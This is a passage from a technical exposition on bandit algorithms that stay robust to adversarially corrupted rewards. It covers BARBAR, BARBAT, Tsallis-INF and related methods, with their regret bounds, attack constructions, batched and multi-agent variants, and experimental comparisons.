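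The third case lets the proof add C instead of multiplying by it. Δᵢ cancels because a larger gap loses more per play but also takes more corruption to hide. It need not cancel in other settings. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* describes support basis exploration, a linear bandit algorithm that also uses only the previous epoch's data and has the same discount of one eighth per epoch. Its regret nevertheless contains a term of order d²C log T / Δ, where d is the number of features. The algorithm explores a fixed set of actions to learn about all features, and the analysis allows for a loss of up to 1 on each exploratory play. An attacker who hides a small gap can therefore cause plays that lose much more than that gap.

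### The guarantee

Gupta and colleagues' main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, BARBAR's regret is at most of order

KC + Σᵢ (log T / Δᵢ) × log((K/δ) log T)

with the sum running over the inferior arms. The factor log T comes from the number of epochs and the second logarithm from λ. Setting δ = 1/T turns this into a limit on expected regret of order K × E[C] + Σᵢ log²(KT)/Δᵢ. Without corruption, this is worse than UCB's guarantee by one logarithmic factor. For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and C = 500, the corruption term KC is 1,000, compared with KC/Δ = 10,000 in the layered scheme, leaving out constants and logarithms in both.

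Gupta and colleagues also construct an attack that makes BARBAR lose on the order of KC, so the factor K is part of the algorithm's actual worst-case loss. Hu and Chen later removed this factor by fixing the epoch lengths in advance.

Gupta and colleagues consider the standard hard case, where every other arm is worse than the best one by Δ = √(K/T) and regret is of order √(KT) even without corruption. The regret term without corruption, Σ 1/Δᵢ, is also about √(KT), so corruption makes little difference as long as KC is no larger than that, which means C up to about √(T/K).

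That case alone is a weak test of robustness, because a learner that played an inferior arm in every round would lose only ΔT, which is also √(KT). The calculation is more useful for bounding regret over all possible gaps. Arms within √(K/T) of the best cannot lose more than √(KT) in total, and arms further away take fewer rounds to identify. BARBAR's regret is therefore at most about √(KT) + KC, up to logarithms, whatever the gaps are. With ten arms and a million rounds, √(KT) is about 3,200, and the corruption term KC does not exceed it until C passes about 316. The corresponding bound for the layered scheme is K^1.5 × C√T, which is already about 32,000 for C = 1. From C = 32 it is larger than T, so it gives no guarantee.

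These comparisons leave out the constants, which are very large in BARBAR. For two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, λ is about 10,600. The first three epochs last 2λ, 8λ and 32λ rounds, about 446,000 in all, and the fourth would last another 1.36 million. If the gap is 0.1, the floor on the estimates is still above the estimated gap at the end of the third epoch, so the learner would pick both arms equally often for the whole million rounds. Its regret would be 50,000, with or without an attack. It would start favouring the better arm only around round 1.8 million. The theorem describes how regret grows with T and C, but running the algorithm on a problem of this size would require a much smaller λ than the proof allows.

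### Why the proof needs recency, randomness and recourse

ρ shrinks by a factor of eight because the learner uses data from the latest epoch only. Suppose it averaged all rewards since the start instead. Ads A and B each get 5,000 showings in an epoch of 10,000 rounds, and the attacker erases all of A's clicks. This uses about 5,000 units of the corruption budget, because A would have earned a click in half of the rounds. A now seems to trail B by 0.3. With λ = 100, the learner schedules about 1,100 showings of A in the next epoch, which has 40,000 rounds.

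If the learner uses only that epoch's data, A's average is back at about 0.5 when the epoch ends, and by then the mistake has lost about 7,800 clicks. If it pools the data, A's average is only 0.09, because the 5,000 false results still outnumber the 1,100 true ones. A looks bad, so the learner shows it too rarely to correct its average. Ignoring noise, A overtakes B only after two further epochs, of 160,000 and 640,000 rounds, and by then the learner has lost about 165,000 clicks. Corrupting a popular arm does lasting damage to a pooled average, because the learner chooses the arm less often by the time the true data arrive.

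The proof uses randomness only to get the term 2Cₘ/Nₘ, but the rest of the proof depends on that term. Suppose the learner kept each arm's number of plays but followed a fixed timetable. With λ = 100 and a gap of 0.2, B gets about 2,500 showings in each epoch, however long the epoch is. An attacker who knows the timetable can add 500 false clicks to those showings and raise B's average from 0.3 to 0.5. If this happens in an epoch of 160,000 rounds, the learner gives B half of the next 640,000 rounds and loses 64,000 clicks. With random picks, closing the same gap would take at least 8,000 units of corruption, ignoring noise.

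This argument holds whether the learner or the attacker acts at random. Gupta and colleagues consider a case in which the attacker corrupts each round independently with probability η. This has the same effect as shifting the arms' means by at most η, so even ordinary elimination has regret only about ηT higher than it would without corruption.

BARBAR never eliminates an arm. This matters when the proof compares each arm with r*, which is reliable only if the learner collects fresh data on the best arm in every epoch. Suppose a learner used recent data and random picks but dropped arms permanently. In an early epoch of 1,000 rounds, about 300 units of corruption would be enough to make it drop an arm that is better by 0.1, and it would lose nearly 100,000 over a million rounds. If it kept the arm, the same corruption would mislead it mainly in the next epoch, where it could lose at most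 400 over 4,000 rounds.

To be able to recover from an attack, BARBAR tests every inferior arm again in each epoch, even when nobody attacks. These repeated tests add a factor of log T to its regret guarantee.

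## How long epochs should be and who controls their length

BARBAR derives the length of each epoch from its gap estimates, so an attacker who distorts those estimates also changes how long the next epoch lasts. A designer can prevent this by fixing all lengths in advance, but still has to choose the length of the shortest epoch and the rate at which epochs grow.

### The shortest safe epoch

When the learner picks arms at random, C units of corruption in an epoch of N rounds move an arm's average by at most about 2C/N, apart from noise. A learner that knows C can therefore make each epoch long enough that the attacker cannot reverse a decision even by using the whole budget in one epoch.

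With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a budget of 500, the attacker can falsify every reward in an epoch of 500 rounds, making the data worthless. In 5,000 rounds, the attacker can still move each average by 0.2, far more than is needed to reverse the order of the arms. In 20,000 rounds, the attacker can move each average by at most 0.05, just enough to make the arms look equal. For a budget C and a gap Δ, this limit is 4C/Δ rounds.

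Since the learner doesn't know Δ, it has to approach this length in steps. For a known C, Gupta and colleagues propose an arm elimination method where epoch m measures every surviving arm to within about 2⁻ᵐ. They give the minimum length as order C + 2ᵐ log(K/δ). By their own error bound, the epoch must be longer, because 2C/N falls to 2⁻ᵐ only when N reaches 2ᵐ⁺¹C, and noise alone requires on the order of 4ᵐ log(K/δ) plays of each surviving arm. At a length of order C, the averages are only starting to be informative, and each further halving of the error from corruption requires doubling the length.

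The longer epochs hardly change the result. By epoch m the learner has dropped every arm whose gap is much larger than 2⁻ᵐ, so playing any remaining arm for 2ᵐ⁺¹C rounds loses only a small multiple of C. Only the best arm remains after about log₂(1/Δ) epochs, which is three or four for a gap Δ of 0.1. The attack therefore adds a loss of order C log(1/Δ), which is within a logarithmic factor of the order C that Gupta and colleagues state.

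The learner fills the rest of the epoch with extra plays of the arm that is currently winning, which removes the factor K from the loss due to corruption. A learner that instead widens its margins by C/n loses about C on each inferior arm, or 4,500 in total for ten arms and a budget of 500. In a long random epoch, the other arms get only the plays that ordinary noise requires. The extra rounds dilute the corruption for all these arms at once, and the learner loses reward in those rounds only if the winning arm is not the best one.

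### An attack that lengthens the next epoch

BARBAR does not know C and lets the data set the length. Gupta and colleagues constructed an attack on it in which one arm always pays 1 and the other K − 1 arms always pay 0. They give only rough constants, but BARBAR's definitions determine them:

1. Before the attack, the best arm's estimated gap is at the floor and the others' are close to 1. In epoch m the learner plans λ4ᵐ⁻¹ plays of the best arm and about λ of each other arm. If m is large, nearly all rounds go to the best arm, and the epoch lasts about λ4ᵐ⁻¹ rounds.
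2. The attacker sets the best arm's reward to 0 in every round of this epoch. This uses one unit per round, so C is about λ4ᵐ⁻¹.
3. At the end of the epoch, all K averages are 0. The reference value r* is slightly negative, because the learner subtracts a noise allowance from each average. No arm falls short of it, so every estimated gap drops to the floor of 2⁻ᵐ.
4. In the next epoch the learner plans λ4ᵐ plays of every arm, which is 4C each. The epoch lasts 4KC rounds and loses 4(K − 1)C.

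Gupta and colleagues give a length of about 2KC rounds and a loss of about (K − 1)C, so the definitions yield twice that length and four times that loss.

With ten arms, the next epoch lasts 40C rounds and the learner loses 36C. Suppose the attacked epoch has 10,000 rounds and C = 10,000. Without the attack, the next epoch would have had about 40,000 rounds, almost all on the best arm. With the attack, it has 400,000 rounds and the learner loses 360,000. The gap reappears in the true rewards almost immediately, but the learner fixed its probabilities at the start of the epoch and cannot use the new evidence until the epoch ends.

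The attacker spends corruption budget on one arm but changes the estimated gaps of all ten. All the gaps are measured from the same reference, so lowering the best arm's average makes every other arm look tied for best. BARBAR then schedules a very long comparison, as it would in an uncorrupted problem with ten nearly equal arms.

Gupta and colleagues show that a learner can block this attack if it knows the best arm's mean reward, μ*. The learner measures every arm's gap from μ* and never lets a gap estimate fall by more than half in one epoch. An arm's planned plays then grow at most fourfold, so the next epoch is at most four times as long as the current one. Corruption adds at most 32C to the planned loss, regardless of the number of arms. But a learner seldom knows μ* in advance, so it usually has to estimate the reference from plays of the best arm, and earlier corruption may have left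 it with too few of them.

### Lengths set in advance

Gupta and colleagues also showed how a learner that knows the smallest gap, Δ, can avoid the factor K. In epoch m it plays the previous epoch's winner 4ᵐ times and every other arm λ/Δ² times. These counts do not depend on the data. To make an arm with gap Δᵢ wrongly win the previous epoch, the attacker needs at least Δᵢ4ᵐ⁻² units of corruption in that epoch, and the learner then loses Δᵢ4ᵐ on that arm in epoch m. Each unit of corruption therefore adds at most 16 to the regret, whatever the number of arms. They left open whether a learner that does not know Δ could also avoid the factor.

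Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, answered this with an algorithm called BARBAT. It keeps BARBAR's estimated gaps, random picks and reliance on the latest epoch, but changes how it divides up the rounds. The length of epoch m is

Nₘ = Kλₘ4ᵐ⁻¹

which depends only on the number of arms and the epoch number. Every arm except the apparent best gets λₘ/gᵢ(m−1)² plays on average, as in BARBAR. The apparent best arm, which is the one with the highest average in the previous epoch, gets all remaining rounds. The plays always fit, because the floor on the estimates limits each arm to λₘ4ᵐ⁻¹ of them.

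This length is the longest that BARBAR's rule would allow for the same λ. The schedule therefore always includes the extra rounds that an attacker could force on BARBAR, and these normally go to the best arm, where they add no regret. With ten arms, nine of which have estimated gaps near 1, epoch 5 has 2,560λ₅ rounds. The nine inferior arms get about 9λ₅ of these, and the apparent best arm gets the rest.

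Suppose an attacker again sets the best arm's reward to 0 for a whole epoch of 10,000 rounds. All ten estimates fall to the floor, as before. This erases what the learner knew, so it divides the next epoch equally among the arms. But the attacker no longer controls the length of that epoch. It has only about 40,000 rounds, so the loss is 36,000, or 3.6C instead of 36C.

The same cancellation occurs in the general proof. In BARBAR, corruption of Cₛ in epoch s can distort estimates by about Cₛ/Nₛ, where the epoch length Nₛ may be as short as λ4ˢ⁻¹. Up to K arms can then each get λ4ˢ plays in the next epoch, so the total harm is of order KCₛ. BARBAT's epoch s is K times as long as that minimum, so the same corruption distorts the estimates K times less, which cancels the factor of K from the misused plays.

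BARBAT also sets a separate failure probability for each epoch. BARBAR uses one probability δ for the whole run, normally 1/T, and its λ is large from the first epoch. A wrong estimate in an early epoch spoils few rounds, so BARBAT can allow a higher failure probability there and use a smaller λₘ. The multiplier then rises slowly as epochs lengthen, and BARBAT does not need T as an input. BARBAT's cap on the averages fixes a flaw in BARBAR that Lu, Wang and Zhang pointed out in their 2021 work on graph bandits.

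Hu and Chen prove that BARBAT's expected regret is at most of order

C + Σᵢ log²T / Δᵢ

This result is within one logarithmic factor of the best possible, given a lower bound of order C + Σᵢ log T / Δᵢ. For ten arms and C = 500, the corruption term falls from 5,000 to 500, ignoring constants.

The extra rounds add to the loss in the early epochs. Until the learner can distinguish the best arm from a close rival with gap Δ, noise may rank the rival first, and the rival then gets all the spare rounds. This can continue until 2⁻ᵐ is about as small as Δ, when the epoch has on the order of Kλₘ/Δ² rounds, so the loss is up to about Kλₘ/Δ. It stops growing once the learner can detect the gap, so the log²T terms outweigh it in a long enough run.

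*Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also removes K from the corruption term. Its algorithm sorts the arms into active and bad ones before each epoch begins. For a single learner, its guarantee is C + K log²T/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, so every arm is treated as if it were the hardest to tell from the best. With ten arms, one of them 0.01 below the best and eight 0.5 below it, K/Δ is 1,000, whereas BARBAT's sum of 1/Δᵢ is 116.

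### Fewer epochs that grow faster

If each epoch is G times as long as the last, one unit of corruption can spoil about G later rounds. Slower growth limits this damage, but some learners cannot update often. A medical trial, for example, may treat patients in a few large waves, with results available only after each wave. In a batched bandit, the learner divides T rounds into L batches and can use the rewards from a batch only after it ends.

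Without an attacker, a few batches are enough. On the order of log log T of them suffice for regret near √(KT), and order log T batches give the usual logarithmic regret, up to logarithmic factors. The attacker makes a small number of batches much more costly. For the batched version of BARBAT, Hu and Chen give an upper bound of order

C × T^(1/(L+3)) + T^(4/(L+3)) × (Σᵢ L log T/Δᵢ + K log T/(LΔ))

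where T^(1/(L+3)) is in effect the growth factor G. The corruption term is C times G, as the simple argument suggests.

The second term contains G⁴ because the effect of old corruption has to fade faster than the epochs grow. In BARBAR, one eighth of the previous distortion carries over to the next estimate, which is small enough when epochs grow fourfold. If they grew a hundredfold, the harm would increase about twelvefold with each epoch. To prevent this, the learner has to reduce the share that carries over to about 1/G², and the noise term by the same factor. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so this takes on the order of G⁴ times as many samples.

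Hu and Chen also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order T^(1/L) × (K + C^(1−1/L)) when the learner fixes the ends of the batches in advance. The table gives both bounds, without constants, for a million rounds, two arms and C = 500.

| Batches L | Corruption term in the upper bound | Multiplier on the learning cost | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,900 | 63,000 | 24,000 |
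| 3 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 6,500 |
| 5 | 2,800 | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 7 | 2,000 | 250 | 1,500 |

Seven batches bring the growth factor down to about four. Adding more batches doesn't slow the growth further, because the algorithm keeps it fourfold. In every row, the multiplier on the learning cost makes the upper bound useless at this length. With a gap of 0.1, the learner can lose at most 100,000, and the bound's second term alone exceeds that even for seven batches. Hu and Chen acknowledge that their upper and lower bounds differ by more than a logarithmic factor only in the batched case.

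An attacker gains a lot when the learner uses few batches. Suppose there are three, ending at rounds 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. An attacker with a budget of 10,000 can make two arms indistinguishable throughout the first two batches, so the learner has to plan the remaining 990,000 rounds with no information. If the gap between the arms is 1, the learner loses 495,000 on average, nearly 50 for each unit of corruption. Moving the end points doesn't help much. The first end point and the two ratios between successive end points multiply to 1,000,000, so at least one of them is 100 or more. Either the first batch has at least 100 rounds, which the learner has to plan without feedback even if there is no attack, or some batch ends at least 100 times later than the one before.

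### Defences that keep all the data

A learner can match these guarantees without discarding anything. Tsallis-INF, published by Zimmert and Seldin in 2021, keeps a running total of each arm's estimated losses, where the loss in a round is 1 minus the reward. If the learner picked an arm with probability w, it divides the loss it sees by w before adding it to that arm's total. When w is 1%, the learner sees the arm's loss only about once in 100 rounds but multiplies it by 100, so on average the total grows at the arm's true rate of loss. In each round, the learner chooses the probabilities that minimise the expected total loss minus a bonus for spreading its picks. This bonus is called a regulariser, and the general method is called "follow the regularised leader", or FTRL.

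The bonus in Tsallis-INF depends on the square roots of the probabilities. In round t, an arm whose total loss exceeds the best arm's by D is played with probability roughly t/D². With honest feedback, D is about Δt, so the probability is about 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, this adds up to about (log T)/Δ² plays of the inferior arm, which is the usual number for a good learner. After 10,000 rounds with a gap Δ of 0.2, the learner plays the inferior arm about once in 400 rounds.

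An attacker who acts before the learner picks an arm can shift the difference between two arms' totals by at most 2C on average, however rarely the learner is playing those arms. The best arm's true lead grows by Δ each round, so it exceeds this shift after about 2C/Δ rounds. With two arms, playing the wrong arm until then loses at most about 2C. In the example, a budget of 500 could cut the lead after 10,000 rounds from 2,000 to 1,000, and the learner would then play the inferior arm about once in 100 rounds instead of once in 400.

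This weighting also corrects the flaw that makes a pooled average fail. Once the learner starts avoiding an arm, it gets few true results about that arm, but each is weighted in proportion to its rarity. The old false data stay in the record, but their share of the total shrinks as the total keeps growing at the true rate.

Measured on true rewards, the resulting regret is of order C + Σᵢ log T/Δᵢ, which is better than BARBAT's guarantee by a factor of log T, or about 14 for a million rounds. There is therefore no theoretical reason to prefer restarts in an ordinary bandit with one learner that can update after every round. Zimmert and Seldin's analysis assumes a single best arm, but later work on FTRL removed this assumption for ordinary bandits.

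### Computation, batches and teams of learners

Hu and Chen accept that FTRL can reach optimal regret, but defend epochs on practical grounds. FTRL solves an optimisation problem in every round, usually without a closed-form solution, while BARBAT computes its probabilities once per epoch, with one division per arm. This saves little computation in ordinary bandits, where Tsallis-INF only has to find one number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it saves more in semi-bandits, where the learner picks a set of d arms in each round and sees the reward of each. Most FTRL analyses outside the ordinary bandit also assume a unique best action, which fails if, say, two ads tie for the highest click rate.

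The experiments with BARBAT ran for 50,000 rounds with 12 or 16 arms and corruption of 2,000 or 5,000, and averaged results over 50 trials. In semi-bandits with sets of three or four arms, BARBAT had lower regret than four FTRL-type algorithms. With 12 arms, it took 0.36 seconds and the strongest competitor took 14.6 seconds. With 16 arms, the times were 0.37 and 12.7 seconds. BARBAT also had lower regret than two FTRL algorithms in graph bandits, where playing one arm can reveal the rewards of others.

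The third experiment used ten learning agents that faced the same arms and could pool their results. It compared BARBAT with the algorithm of Ghaffari and colleagues, which also shares data, and with ten separate copies of BARBAR and ten of an FTRL algorithm. BARBAT again had the lowest regret per agent, and its regret rose least when corruption increased from 2,000 to 5,000. BARBAT took 0.13 seconds, while the separate FTRL learners took 1.5 seconds with 12 arms and 1.9 with 16.

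These results support the claim about speed better than the claim about robustness. In the ten-agent test, each FTRL learner used only its own data, while BARBAT's agents shared theirs, so part of the difference comes from that sharing. In the comparison with BARBAR, the λ from BARBAR's proof, with 12 arms and δ = 0.01, would make its first epoch last about 146,000 rounds, nearly three times the length of the whole experiment. Unless Hu and Chen used a much smaller λ, BARBAR picked arms uniformly at random throughout. None of the three experiments compares BARBAT with Tsallis-INF on an ordinary single-learner bandit, where theory favours Tsallis-INF.

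The case for epochs is stronger when updates are rare or several agents work together. The probabilities do not change within an epoch, so a learner can handle thousands of rounds in parallel and wait for the rewards. Standard FTRL needs each round's result before it can compute the next probabilities. With several agents, each plays its share of the epoch with the same probabilities and announces its total reward for each arm at the end. The agents then compute the next probabilities from the combined totals. The number of announcements each agent makes grows only with log T. According to Hu and Chen's bound, the regret per agent, including the corruption term, falls in proportion to the number of agents. For example, ten agents facing a total corruption of 5,000 have a corruption term of 500 each.

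Fixed lengths matter even more if agents can communicate only with their neighbours in a network. Under BARBAR's rule, agents with different data would compute different epoch lengths and fall out of step, and an attacker could drive them further apart by corrupting only some of them. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) adapts the epoch method to such networks with an algorithm called DeMABAR. DeMABAR's epoch lengths do not depend on the rewards, so all agents start and finish each epoch together and exchange information only at those points. The algorithm also filters what agents receive from their neighbours, since some agents may be hostile, choosing arms arbitrarily and sending false reports.

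## What the attacker can see and when it strikes

Epoch defences that pick arms at random assume an attacker who must fix each round's corruption before the learner picks. Research papers call an attacker "adaptive" in several senses, and they affect an epoch defence in different ways:

- The attacker may see the current pick before it alters the reward.
- It may know when each epoch starts and ends.
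- It may have a budget unknown to the learner, who then cannot tell whether the attack is over.
- The true rewards themselves may depend on what the learner did earlier.

### Seeing the current pick

Suppose the learner plays an arm in 100 of an epoch's 10,000 rounds, chosen at random. An action-blind attacker, who must act before the learner picks an arm, has to corrupt nearly all 10,000 rounds to falsify everything the learner sees from that arm. An action-aware attacker, who sees the pick first, needs to corrupt only those 100.

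This removes the main advantage of BARBAR's long epochs. BARBAR plays an inferior arm about the same number of times in every epoch, so an attacker who is action-aware or knows a fixed timetable no longer needs more corruption to poison that arm's estimate in a longer epoch. A strike in a late, long epoch again does as much damage per unit of corruption as it did against restarted elimination.

In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues proved that an action-aware attacker can make any learner lose on the order of KC. In their example, one of K noiseless arms gives a small reward ε and the others give 0. Whenever the learner plays the arm with reward ε, the attacker changes the reward to 0. Each change uses ε of the budget C, so the attacker can hide the arm for C/ε plays.

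With ten arms, ε = 0.1 and C = 500, the attacker can hide the good arm for 5,000 plays. After 25,000 rounds, at least five arms have had at most 5,000 plays each, and the good arm may be any of them. If it is, the learner has lost 0.1 in at least 20,000 rounds, or 2,000 in total. An action-blind attacker facing random picks would have to corrupt the good arm in all 25,000 rounds, which takes 2,500 units. The value of ε does not matter, because a smaller reward takes less corruption to hide, but the learner also loses less per round by missing it.

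A learner that knows C can match this limit up to constants, and it needs neither restarts nor random picks. Wang and colleagues analysed elimination with margins widened by C/n, the method that Lykouris and colleagues had proposed against action-blind attackers. These margins already allow for the whole budget, whichever rounds the attacker chooses, so seeing the pick gives it no advantage. The regret is of order

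Σᵢ log T/Δᵢ + KC

The factor K that BARBAT removed is therefore unavoidable once the attacker sees the pick.

### Seeing the pick with an unknown budget

The widened margins protect the learner only if the budget it assumes is at least as large as the real budget, C. If the learner doesn't know C, an action-aware attacker can do much more harm. As in the attacks on standard algorithms, the attacker has to alter rewards only in the rare rounds when the learner tries a better arm than the one the attacker is promoting. It can therefore cause a loss proportional to T with only about as much corruption as the learner's regret on uncorrupted data.

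The learner can become more robust only by accepting more regret when nobody attacks. Wang and colleagues show that if a regret guarantee has the form T^α + C^β, with α between 1/2 and 1, then β must be at least 1/α. If the learner's regret without an attack is about √T, the attack term can be no better than C², because a budget of about √T is enough to ruin the learner. Over a million rounds, that budget is about 1,000 units. If the learner instead accepts regret of T^(2/3), or 10,000, without an attack, the budget needed to ruin it also rises to about 10,000. A learner whose regret without an attack is of order log T has almost no protection.

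Their algorithm for this case, PE-WR, has regret of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms. Like the algorithm in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, it eliminates arms in phases with a shrinking allowance for corruption. Each phase is twice as long as the last and uses fresh averages. Even if the learner eliminates the best arm, it keeps one that is nearly as good, which limits the extra regret to order KC².

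That limit can be too large to help. For two arms and a million rounds, PE-WR's allowance starts at 500 and begins to halve after about 2,000 rounds. If the gap between the arms is 0.1, an attacker can make PE-WR eliminate the better arm with about 840 units of corruption in one phase of 4,096 rounds. The learner's regret is then nearly 100,000. This is consistent with the bound KC², which exceeds a million here.

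Wang and colleagues also tried running about log₂ T copies of elimination with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, with a master algorithm choosing among them. Depending on the master, the regret is about KC√T or √(KC) × T^(2/3). Ignoring K and constants, PE-WR's guarantee is the best of the three up to a budget of about T^(4/9), or 460 in a million rounds, and the T^(2/3) guarantee is better for larger budgets.

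Plain restarts look better in this setting than they did before. In the illustrative model of fixed epochs, the loss is TJ/W + CΔW/p. Setting W = √T, which requires no estimate of C, makes this √T × (J + CΔ/p), which grows with C√T, as does the first of the two master-algorithm bounds. Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee of the form √T × C^β cannot have β below 1, so for a fixed gap, restarting elimination every √T rounds has about the right dependence on T and C for a bound of that type. This applies only to very long runs, since in the worked example with a million rounds, relearning would take up all of each 1,000-round epoch.

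### The action-aware case in October 2026

For linear bandits with d features, researchers have largely settled the case in which the learner knows C. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, allow the true rewards to change from round to round at an adversary's choice, while a second adversary falsifies each observed reward after seeing the pick. They prove regret of

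√(dT log K) + dC

up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second matches a lower bound of order dC. The previous best result, by Liu and colleagues in 2024, had √(d³T) as its first term for general sets of actions, and Di and Gu reduce this to d√T.

Tsallis-INF and similar algorithms use inverse-probability weighting, which gives the most weight to rewards from actions the learner rarely chooses. This is harmless against an action-blind attacker, because the learner rarely sees those rewards, but an action-aware attacker can wait until the learner picks one of these actions and then corrupt its reward. Di and Gu replace the inverse probability with a radius for each action, which limits how far one false reward can move the estimates. The radii never shrink, and a matching term in the rule for choosing actions cancels the remaining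 distortion.

The method keeps all its data and does not restart. It also needs the budget C as an input, so it does not avoid the trade-off that Wang and colleagues found for unknown budgets. The d√T rate for general action sets requires a list of actions whose length grows exponentially with d, and Di and Gu leave finding an efficient algorithm as an open problem.

### Knowing the schedule but not the draws

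An attacker who knows when epochs begin and end gains little against BARBAR. Gupta and colleagues prove their error bound separately for each epoch, taking everything before it as given. The epoch's start, its length and the probability of each arm are then fixed numbers that the attacker may know. Only the coming picks are still random, and the shift of about 2Cₘ/Nₘ depends on no other source of randomness.

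The attacker can still choose which epoch to corrupt, and when within it, but neither choice helps much. A longer epoch takes proportionately more corruption to distort, and each round counts equally in the epoch's average, so corrupting the opening rounds does no more damage than corrupting later ones. Both choices help the attacker more against restarted elimination, because it makes its decisions early in each epoch and doesn't recheck them.

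Keeping the schedule secret would not help restarted elimination much either, because an adaptive attacker sees past picks and notices within a few rounds that the learner has gone back to trying every arm. The random draws, however, must stay secret. An attacker that learns the seed of the random-number generator can compute each pick in advance, which makes it effectively action-aware, as it already is against UCB and elimination.

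### What an unknown budget costs against an action-blind attacker

An action-blind attacker also benefits when the learner does not know C, though far less. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) studies a seller who posts a price to each arriving buyer. The buyer's valuation depends on d known features, and the buyer purchases if the price is no higher than that valuation. The seller learns only whether the buyer purchased, and an attacker can falsify that feedback in C rounds.

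A seller who knows C can divide past observations into more than twice as many separate sets as there can be bad observations. Most sets are then clean, so the seller can discard the extreme predictions. The regret is of order Cd + d² log T. If C is unknown, the seller keeps a single set and restarts by discarding it whenever a new answer contradicts the set's prediction, not on a fixed schedule. The seller must also occasionally post a price slightly above the prediction, because only an unexpected sale can reveal that the prediction is too low. These tests add d log² T to the regret.

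Castiglioni and Stradi prove that a seller without knowledge of C cannot avoid the log² T term if its guarantee has to hold with probability at least 1 − 1/T. The proof already works with a single, constant valuation:

1. Suppose the seller guarantees regret of at most C + b log² T, for some small constant b. If the valuation is 1/2 and nobody attacks, every price above 1/2 loses 1/2. The seller can therefore post at most 2b log² T such prices.
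2. Divide the run into intervals that each stretch from round s + 1 to round 9s. There are on the order of log T of them, so at least one contains only order log T high prices with probability of about one half or more.
3. Now let the valuation be 1. The attacker falsifies all s rounds before that interval and another s rounds at random inside it, so C = 2s. In these rounds the seller sees a sale only if the price is at most 1/2.
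4. Each high price in the interval has about a one-in-eight chance of falling in a falsified round. With probability at least 1/√T, all of them do. The seller then sees the same answers as in the honest case and posts the same prices.
5. It charges at most half the valuation for almost 8s rounds and loses at least 3.75s, while its guarantee allows at most 3s. The overall probability of this is about 1/(2√T), far more than the permitted 1/T.

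The attacker fixes its rounds before the start and never adapts. The attack is possible because the seller doesn't know the corruption budget C. A seller who knew C could set different prices in the two cases even while seeing identical answers. By contrast, Lykouris and colleagues prove an order-C loss for bandits with low honest regret, and this loss remains even if the learner knows that the corruption is either zero or a given amount.

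Castiglioni and Stradi state the theorem only for pricing, but the proof seems to carry over to an ordinary bandit. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 1/2, while arm B gives 0 in the honest case and 1 in the attacked one. As with high prices in the original proof, only plays of B can distinguish the cases, and the attacker hides B's reward in the same rounds. If this is right, BARBAR's extra logarithm for retesting arms in every epoch is necessary for a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − 1/T. Tsallis-INF avoids it only because its bound is on expected regret. The practical difference may be slight, since the constants in the proof make b about 0.005, and b log² T is then less than 1 for a million rounds.

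### Early and periodic attacks in an experiment

In *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of timing the same number of corrupted rounds. In a cascading bandit, the learner shows a short list, and the user reads down it and clicks on the first attractive item. Their simulation had 500 items, lists of five and a million rounds. The attacker promoted the least attractive item by erasing clicks on all the others.

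The periodic attack corrupted 10,000 rounds, left the next 90,000 uncorrupted and then repeated the cycle. The early attack corrupted only the first 100,000 rounds. A second test used film ratings from the Movielens dataset and ran for two million rounds, with an early attack on the first 200,000. Xie and colleagues averaged all results over ten trials. The table shows the regret of four of the six algorithms they tested.

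| Algorithm | Simulated, periodic | Simulated, early | Movielens, periodic | Movielens, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered elimination, C known | 2,499 | 68,876 | 4,246 | 24,327 |
| Layered elimination, C unknown | 4,930 | 72,468 | 51,246 | 66,342 |
| UCB for lists | 23,290 | 134,457 | 208,507 | 114,811 |
| RBA, designed for adversarial rewards | 31,318 | 81,415 | 89,039 | 92,246 |

In the simulated test, the early attack harmed every algorithm more than the periodic attack did. It multiplied the regret of layered elimination with known C by about 28 and that of UCB by about six. Xie and colleagues explain that elimination is hard to disturb later because it cannot bring back items it has dropped. On Movielens, however, the periodic attack harmed UCB more.

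Part of the early loss was unavoidable, since the learner can't learn anything useful from 100,000 rounds of erased clicks. But random lists would have lost only about 20,000 in those rounds. The rest must have come from lists that were worse than random or from false data that still misled the learner after the attack. A restart could reduce the loss from false data, but none of the six algorithms restarts, so the experiment doesn't show by how much. The experiment also doesn't include an attacker who waits for a favourable moment, the main danger for a learner that does restart.

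The smallest regret figures call for caution. With the margins in Xie and colleagues' theorems, elimination could not drop any item until each of the 500 items had been observed about 350 times. This would take about 50,000 rounds of nearly random lists and produce a regret of about 10,000, four times the reported 2,499, so the experiment probably used narrower margins than the theory requires. The proof also assumes that the attack is independent of which layer acts, but in the stated model the attacker sees the recommended list, which may reveal the layer.

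### Rewards that react to the learner

So far, the attacker has falsified reports of the rewards, while the arms themselves have stayed the same. An opponent may instead change the true rewards in response to the learner's behaviour, as a competitor might by adjusting its prices. Ordinary regret is then a poor measure, because it compares the learner's reward with what another arm would have yielded in the same rounds, as if the opponent would still have reacted to the original picks.

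Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. It compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had played one arm throughout and the adversary had reacted to that choice. They use losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards.

No learner can keep policy regret low against an opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose the learner plays arm A first with probability 1/2. If it does, the opponent sets every later loss to 1 for all arms. Otherwise, the opponent sets them all to 0. Over T rounds, the learner loses about T/2 on average, while one that always played B would lose nothing. The learner's ordinary regret is still zero, because all arms have the same loss in each round. A restart doesn't help, because it erases the learner's records but leaves the opponent's memory intact.

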